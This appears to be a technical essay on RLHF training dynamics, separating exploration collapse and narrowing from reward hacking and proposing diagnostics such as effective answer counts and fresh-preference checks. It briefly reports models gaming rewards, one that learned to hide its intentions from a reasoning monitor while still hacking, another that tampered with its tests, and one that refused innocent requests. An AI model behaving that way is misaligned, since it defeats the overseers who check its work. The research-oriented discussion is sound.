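Labellers who try to encourage exploration can end up preventing it. In the Atari experiments, agents trained on human comparisons did clearly worse than agents trained on simulated comparisons in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Ibarz and colleagues had told the labellers, who had no experience of reinforcement learning, to judge only the outcome in each clip, but some preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless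 behaviour.

Christiano and colleagues had similar difficulty with Q*bert, where agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level. They suggest that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. A labeller who reads a long answer quickly may also find it hard to judge, although neither Atari study tested this with text.

### Forcing a model to stop copying

Forced exploration helped in a study of a different problem, rewriting search queries. Teng Wang and colleagues' *SAGE* (not the earlier paper of the same name on rare correct solutions) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. The reward was a standard retrieval score between 0 and 1, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results.

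The model often learned to copy the original question. Copying was a safe choice because, on the HotpotQA dataset, the original questions scored 0.663, while the untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637. To discourage copying, the researchers replaced an instruction to keep the question unless a better one was available with an instruction to explore alternatives. They also subtracted a small penalty whenever the model copied the question.

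| Training | Retrieval score | Share of questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to keep the question if nothing better is found | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Instruction to explore | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Instruction to explore, with a penalty for copying | 0.692 | 99.8% |

Changing the instruction produced the whole improvement in retrieval. The penalty then eliminated nearly all the remaining copying, but the score fell slightly, perhaps because some questions were already worded as well as they could be. (The text gives the penalty as 0.05 and the table of results gives it as 0.02.)

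The copying, which the paper calls reward hacking, was exploration collapse. Copied questions received accurate retrieval scores, but the model had settled on a decent option and stopped trying better ones. Because the reward measured retrieval directly and was not learned from preferences, an unusual rewrite could not score highly through a reward model's error. The result therefore shows that forced exploration can help when the reward is reliable.

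### Pessimism's Paradox

If exploration protects against hacking, a model that enters online training with less variety might hack more. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report this effect in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B with DPO, setting $\beta$ at 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each version further on grade-school mathematics problems, using the average score of three fixed reward models as the reward, and measured the true reward by answer accuracy.

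They measured hacking as the learned reward minus the true reward, each divided by its starting value, and added up this gap over the run wherever it was positive. This cumulative damage rose with $\beta$, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8. They argue that a higher $\beta$ lowers the policy's entropy, which leaves fewer ways to improve the true reward and directs training towards the reward models' errors.

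This is weak support for the argument. Three results fall in increasing order by chance one time in six, so the ordering alone cannot justify the reported significance level below 0.05. Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, although they recommend at least three runs for future tests.

The data show little evidence of the proposed cause. After DPO, the three versions had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82. During online training, entropy rose by about 0.0025 in the most conservative version and fell by about 0.004 in the least conservative, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. The reward models' scores differed more on the most conservative version's responses, but those responses were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data.

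The gap was negative for most of training, which means the true reward was doing better than the learned one, relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret a negative gap in the opposite way, as a sign that the learned reward overestimated performance. At the lowest $\beta$ the gap fell as far as −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. For example, if the model had got no answers right in the first accuracy test, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of about that size. Almost any correct answer would then hide the hacking in that run, and its low damage score would mean little.

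The paper's proposition that entropy never rises as $\beta$ increases also contradicts its proof sketch and appendix, which derive that entropy never falls. The derivation leaves out a term for the reference model, so it holds only if the reference model spreads its probability evenly. In general, entropy can rise or fall as $\beta$ increases. For example, if the reference model gives one answer 90% and another 10%, and the rarer answer scores 0.22 points higher, the optimum at $\beta=0.1$ is an even split. A very large $\beta$ brings back the 90–10 split, which has lower entropy. The proposed effect is therefore possible, but the proof does not establish it.

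The three versions also differed in their online training. The online penalty was proportional to $\beta$, so before an adjustment for each batch it was almost eight times as large for the most conservative version as for the least conservative. Therefore, even a reliable difference in damage could not be attributed to the offline stage alone.

### Varying exploration under a fixed rule

A direct test would train the same policy against one frozen preference-based reward model at several strengths of exploration, then compare the true rewards. A brief search for experiments from 2026 found none of this kind. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) is the closest match, but it varied exploration under a majority-vote reward.

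The training method uses no labels. The model answers a problem several times and earns reward for the answers that agree with the most common one. If the most common answer is wrong, the model is rewarded for repeating it. The voting rule stays fixed during training, but the answer it selects can change.

Hwang and Hwang show mathematically that exploration must exceed a threshold to prevent collapse, and that the threshold can depend on the policy's initial probabilities. In one version of their model, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an extra term pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. With ten possible answers, the policy always collapses onto one answer if this term's weight is below 0.1, and always spreads out if it is above 0.28. Between those values, preventing collapse takes a weight of 0.18 if the leading answer starts at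 20% and 0.27 if it starts at 40%, so a smaller weight is enough if exploration begins before one answer dominates.

The weight that a bonus for rare answers needs also depends on when the program adds the bonus. If the program adds it before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the weight must be above $1/\log(G-1)$ for groups of $G$ samples, which is 0.37 for groups of 16. If the program adds it after the division, the required weight is two to three times as large.

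Hwang and Hwang tested the bonus on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 500 mathematics problems. Adding it before the division prevented collapse and increased the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, but lowered its accuracy on a single attempt. They also prove that exploration which treats all answers alike does not change their order of probability. It can keep a correct answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong one that was more common to begin with. Changing the order requires a checker, a labeller or a better reward model that can recognise the correct answer.

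## Telling narrowing and reward hacking apart in a training run

Most training dashboards show the learned reward and the KL divergence from the reference model. Both rise whether a policy is improving, narrowing or hacking its reward, so the curves look much the same in all three cases. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, detecting reward hacking requires fresh human judgements, while detecting narrowing requires a measure computed across many outputs. A developer who runs only one of these checks can miss the other problem.

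### Learned reward and fresh preference

The learned reward shows whether the updates are working but doesn't establish that the responses are good. Its average also hides which responses score highest. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which studies a method where a teacher model scores a student model's own text, describes a check that a developer can run before training. The researchers sorted the student's responses by score into ten equal groups, then compared the groups for accuracy, length and repetition. Faulty responses were rare, but the teacher scored them highly, and training then made them more common. A developer using a reward model can run the same check and read the highest-scoring tenth of the responses.

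Fresh preference is the share of new comparisons that the current policy wins against a fixed opponent, such as the reference model. It is the measure closest to the true reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that over-optimisation is hard to detect during training without labels on the kinds of response the policy is exploring.

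Those labels are expensive, and if the win rate falls from 60% to 55% between two checkpoints, it takes about 780 comparisons at each for the drop to be twice its standard error. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that a ranking based on 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500. *Open Problems* also notes that the reward model and its evaluation both rely on human approval, so they tend to fail together.

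An implementation error can also cause a fall in fresh preference. Verma describes runs in which the training and evaluation programs formatted prompts differently, so the reward rose while the test results fell. Badly formatted outputs were common in evaluation and absent in training, which pointed to the mismatch. *Evaluation Blindness* describes a bug in a widely used training library that corrupted the updates while the loss and reward curves looked normal. A contributor found it only by comparing the code with a published specification.

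### Distance and disagreement

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. Wang and colleagues point out that it combines every departure from the reference model into one number, so a policy can adopt a flattering tone while adding little to the total. If the reference model opens one response in twenty by praising the user's question, and the policy learns to do so every time but changes nothing else, the divergence is $\ln 20$, or 3.0. If the reference model chooses equally among four explanations of autumn leaves and the policy always gives the same one, the divergence is $\ln 4$, or 1.4. In Song and colleagues' summarisation test, trained policies had divergences of 27 to 69, so either change would be hard to detect from the total.

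*Open Problems* also suggests tracking disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. Responses that raise disagreement may be exploits or improvements, so it makes sense to label them. Low disagreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share a mistake.

A stress test can catch some shared mistakes. In the version Wang and colleagues describe, the developer makes two altered versions of the policy's responses, one with only the formatting changed and one with the meaning damaged. If changing the formatting affects the score more than damaging the meaning does, recent gains in reward probably came from formatting. The test can only catch mistakes involving features that somebody has thought to alter.

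Wang and colleagues also warn that the policy can learn to exploit any measure used to steer training. They cite an experiment in which a monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. Once the model was trained against the monitor, it learned to hide its intentions and kept hacking. At least one measure should therefore stay out of the training objective.

### Token entropy

Token entropy takes little extra compute to measure, because the training program already has the probabilities it needs. It tracks variety of wording fairly well. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and the variety of word sequences during the training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

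*DyJR* (2026) measured variety of method in a model that turns questions into database queries using several labelled procedures. After training with GRPO, the model used only one procedure in 32 samples on 95% of the test questions. After training with the paper's own method, which draws on recent successful responses to preserve variety, it used at least two on 89%. In a separate test, adding a standard entropy bonus, which rewards uncertainty about the next token, to GRPO left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 29.7% against 29.8%, while the paper's method reached 34.1%.

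Average entropy over a batch can also hide collapse on individual prompts. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy varies widely between prompts, and even between responses to the same prompt. If nine prompts in ten keep an entropy of 0.20 and the tenth falls to 0.02, the average drops only from 0.20 to about 0.18.

Comparing stages of training is no more reliable. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that variety of meaning is nearly three times as sensitive to entropy after fine-tuning as before, so a threshold that suits a base model may be wrong for a fine-tuned one.

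### Counting the answers

A more direct measure of variety is to sample the same prompt repeatedly, group the responses that give the same answer and count the groups. A plain count gives too much weight to rare groups, so a better measure is the effective answer count, which is the exponential of the group entropy:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Big(-\sum_g p_g\ln p_g\Big)$$

Here $p_g$ is the share of responses in group $g$. Suppose one policy writes 16 explanations of autumn leaves that fall into groups of 13, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.8125, 0.125 and 0.0625, the entropy is 0.60 and the effective count is about 1.8. If a second policy's 16 explanations fall into four groups of 4, its effective count is 4. Comparing only the number of groups, 3 and 4, makes the two policies look much more alike than they are.

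The count depends on how the developer forms the groups. Treating every difference in wording as a new group would usually give 16 groups. Grouping by idea is more informative, but it misses other patterns, such as stories that all end in consolation. The developer should also group the responses to each prompt separately, because answers to different prompts differ anyway and pooling them would hide the narrowing.

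Sixteen samples give only a rough estimate. They miss an answer with a probability of 5% about 44% of the time, so a change on one prompt may be due to chance. An average over a few hundred prompts is more reliable, as long as the number of samples and the sampling temperature stay the same.

Scoring responses one at a time can't reveal narrowing, even if the judge is perfect. If four jokes each deserve 8 out of 10, a policy that produces each of them a quarter of the time has the same average, spread and worst score as a policy that always produces the first. *Evaluation Blindness* cites a study of deployed agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A language model acting as judge can detect some of this narrowing, but only if it receives several responses together, with instructions to assess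 their variety.

When a program can check answers, success within $k$ attempts, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in $k$ tries, can also help detect narrowing. A policy that solves every problem half the time has the same single-attempt accuracy, 50%, as one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Within 16 attempts, however, the first solves almost every problem and the second still solves half. If single-attempt accuracy rises while success within 16 attempts falls, the policy has probably stopped producing some solutions that used to work.

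This measure doesn't count different solutions, so a policy that solves every problem by the same method still scores 100%. It also rewards guessing, since random answers to questions with four options succeed within 16 attempts 99% of the time. Open-ended requests have no checker, and the learned reward is not a substitute for one.

### A logged fall in entropy

Entropy curves need careful interpretation. For example, the entropy of the search agent mentioned at the start fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. Verma trained this 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using a reward that a program computed. The endpoints come from the training log, but the published curve between them is interpolated, so it cannot show when entropy fell fastest.

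The exponential of the entropy gives the effective number of choices. At a typical point in a response, the policy went from 1.21 effective choices of token to 1.07. Over 100 tokens, the total entropy fell from 18.8 to 7.0, which corresponds to a drop from about 146 million equally likely responses to about 1,100. Even the collapsed policy could have had about a thousand versions of each answer, but we cannot tell from entropy alone whether they contained many ideas or one idea in many wordings.

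Verma argues that the responses in each group became alike, so their rewards stopped differing and learning stalled. That explanation is plausible when a program assigns the reward, because similar answers then earn the same score. In preference training, the same fall could look healthy because the average learned reward may keep rising slowly.

In other runs in the book, entropy did not always track learning. In one, entropy stayed up but accuracy zigzagged. In others, low entropy went with real improvement, and Verma advises reading entropy alongside validation results. In a series of four failed versions, the number of search turns per question rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell, giving an earlier warning. Verma suggests treating 1.5 times the usual number of turns as an alarm, but calibrated this threshold only on those runs. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalents to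 search turns would be response length, the use of headings and repeated opening phrases.

### Four patterns and what to try first

In the table, falling variety means a drop in the effective answer count, not in token entropy. The remedies are starting points, because each pattern has more than one possible cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward rises while fresh preference falls | Reward hacking | Confirm that training and evaluation format prompts identically, then read the highest-scoring tenth of current responses | Return to the checkpoint with the best fresh preference, label the overrated responses and refit the reward model |
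| Learned reward and fresh preference both rise while variety falls | Narrowing onto good answers | Have people compare the answers that disappeared with those that remain | If the lost answers were as good, choose training pairs in which rare good answers win |
| Variety rises while quality falls | Too strong an exploration or entropy bonus, or hacking of a diversity reward | See whether the new variety consists of ideas or of noise, such as stray tokens and changes of language | Lower the bonus, and pay any diversity reward only above a quality threshold |
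| Entropy falls after the reward has stalled | Updates that amplify tiny score differences, or a task the policy has already mastered | Measure the effective answer count and, if a checker exists, success within $k$ attempts | If these are falling too, return to a checkpoint from before the stall and loosen the upper clipping limit; if they are steady, stop the run |

Verma gives examples of the first and third patterns from training with rewards computed by a program. In one run, a reward with several components climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In another series of runs, an entropy bonus either failed to prevent collapse or, at higher weights, taught the model to produce incoherent text.

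Hacking and narrowing can also occur together, as in the three-answer example at $\beta=0.02$, where the policy almost always gave the overrated answer C. Correcting the reward model should come first, because restoring variety alone leaves C's score too high, and further training would make the policy favor C again. After the correction, it is better to resume training from a checkpoint that still gives answers A and B.

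Narrowing and reward hacking become harder to tell apart as training continues. *Open Problems* explains that features the reward model underrates gradually disappear from the policy's samples, so labellers lose the chance to correct the scores for those features. Keeping a few early checkpoints requires only storage and preserves a source of answers that have those features.

### More varied than the target

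Whether a count is too low or too high depends on how varied the responses should be. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares a model's variety with that of the people it should resemble. Its basic measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. For the groups of 13, 2 and 1, this is $\sum_g p_g^2=0.68$. Its inverse, 1.5, is another effective count, which gives rare answers less weight. The model's collision probability divided by the human one is 1 if the model and the people are equally varied, more than 1 if the model is too narrow, and less than 1 if it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

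The paper tested four Gemma and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning they had roughly a third to two-thirds of the variety of human respondents. The fourth was close to 1. On programming problems, where the researchers compared the structure of programs rather than exact matches, median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models wrote less varied programs than people did, and both Qwen models wrote more varied ones.

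Some of the extra variety in the Qwen programs may come from mistakes, because the models' programs only had to parse as valid Python, while the human programs had passed the problem's tests. For one model, the figure before fine-tuning covers only 986 of the 2,647 problems.

Fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. Beyond about 3,000 survey examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey were within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio that had started close to 1 rose to 2.22 before falling back. The paper proves that the difference between the two collision probabilities cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. Since a collision probability is at most 1, the bound is useful only when that divergence is below 1, which is hard to achieve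 for whole responses.

These results show that a developer needs a target for how varied answers should be before deciding whether a policy is too narrow. The target for survey answers can be the population's answers, but somebody has to decide how many explanations are worth keeping when the request is to explain autumn leaves. The results all concern supervised fine-tuning, so they do not show that preference training produces over-dispersion.

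### When narrowing is desirable

Narrowing is desirable when the alternatives are worse. *Open Problems* gives the example of an assistant that is 90% sure the answer to a question is "yes". It should always answer "probably", rather than "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10% of the time. Other preferences are about the overall distribution of outputs, so no single response can satisfy them. An example is a preference for a balance of men and women among the doctors in a model's stories.

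*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which considers using language models to predict what people would write, suggests that narrowing, or mode collapse, might even be desirable for safety. Pretraining pushes a model to cover everything people write but does much less to stop it from producing text that nobody would write. Training on human approval discourages such text. A narrower model is also easier to predict, since a few samples show most of what users will receive.

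The same paper qualifies this view with the example of a model that learned to avoid harm by refusing innocent requests. It also takes mode collapse as a hint that trained models may depart from theory in more troubling ways. Predictability is useful only if the predicted answer is good. In *Countdown-Code*, the larger model tampered with its tests more often when it always chose the most likely token than when it sampled. A narrow model that gets a question wrong also gives that wrong answer to everyone who asks.

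*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that although narrowing can confine a model to safe outputs, it necessarily removes rare knowledge and varied reasoning too. That claim is too strong, because answers with equal scores keep their relative frequencies at the standard objective's optimum. In practice, though, a rare answer can disappear with hardly any change in the policy's average score.

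A policy can also stop serving minority preferences without lowering its overall win rate. In studies that *Open Problems* cites, labellers agreed with each other or with researchers 63% to 77% of the time, so disagreement is common. Suppose 60% of users prefer short explanations and 40% prefer long ones. An earlier policy wrote each kind half the time, and the new one writes only short explanations. If ties count as half a win, the new policy beats the old one 55% of the time, so preference measured with fresh comparisons improves. Among users who prefer long explanations, however, it wins only 25% of the time. Recording which labeller made each choice would let a developer see this difference.

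Developers can partly resolve the disagreement by preserving good alternative answers during training and narrowing the output afterwards. This order is safer because lowering the sampling temperature can narrow a finished model, but raising it cannot restore answers the model has almost stopped giving. The developer can then narrow the output to one answer for an arithmetic problem and keep several for a request for story ideas.
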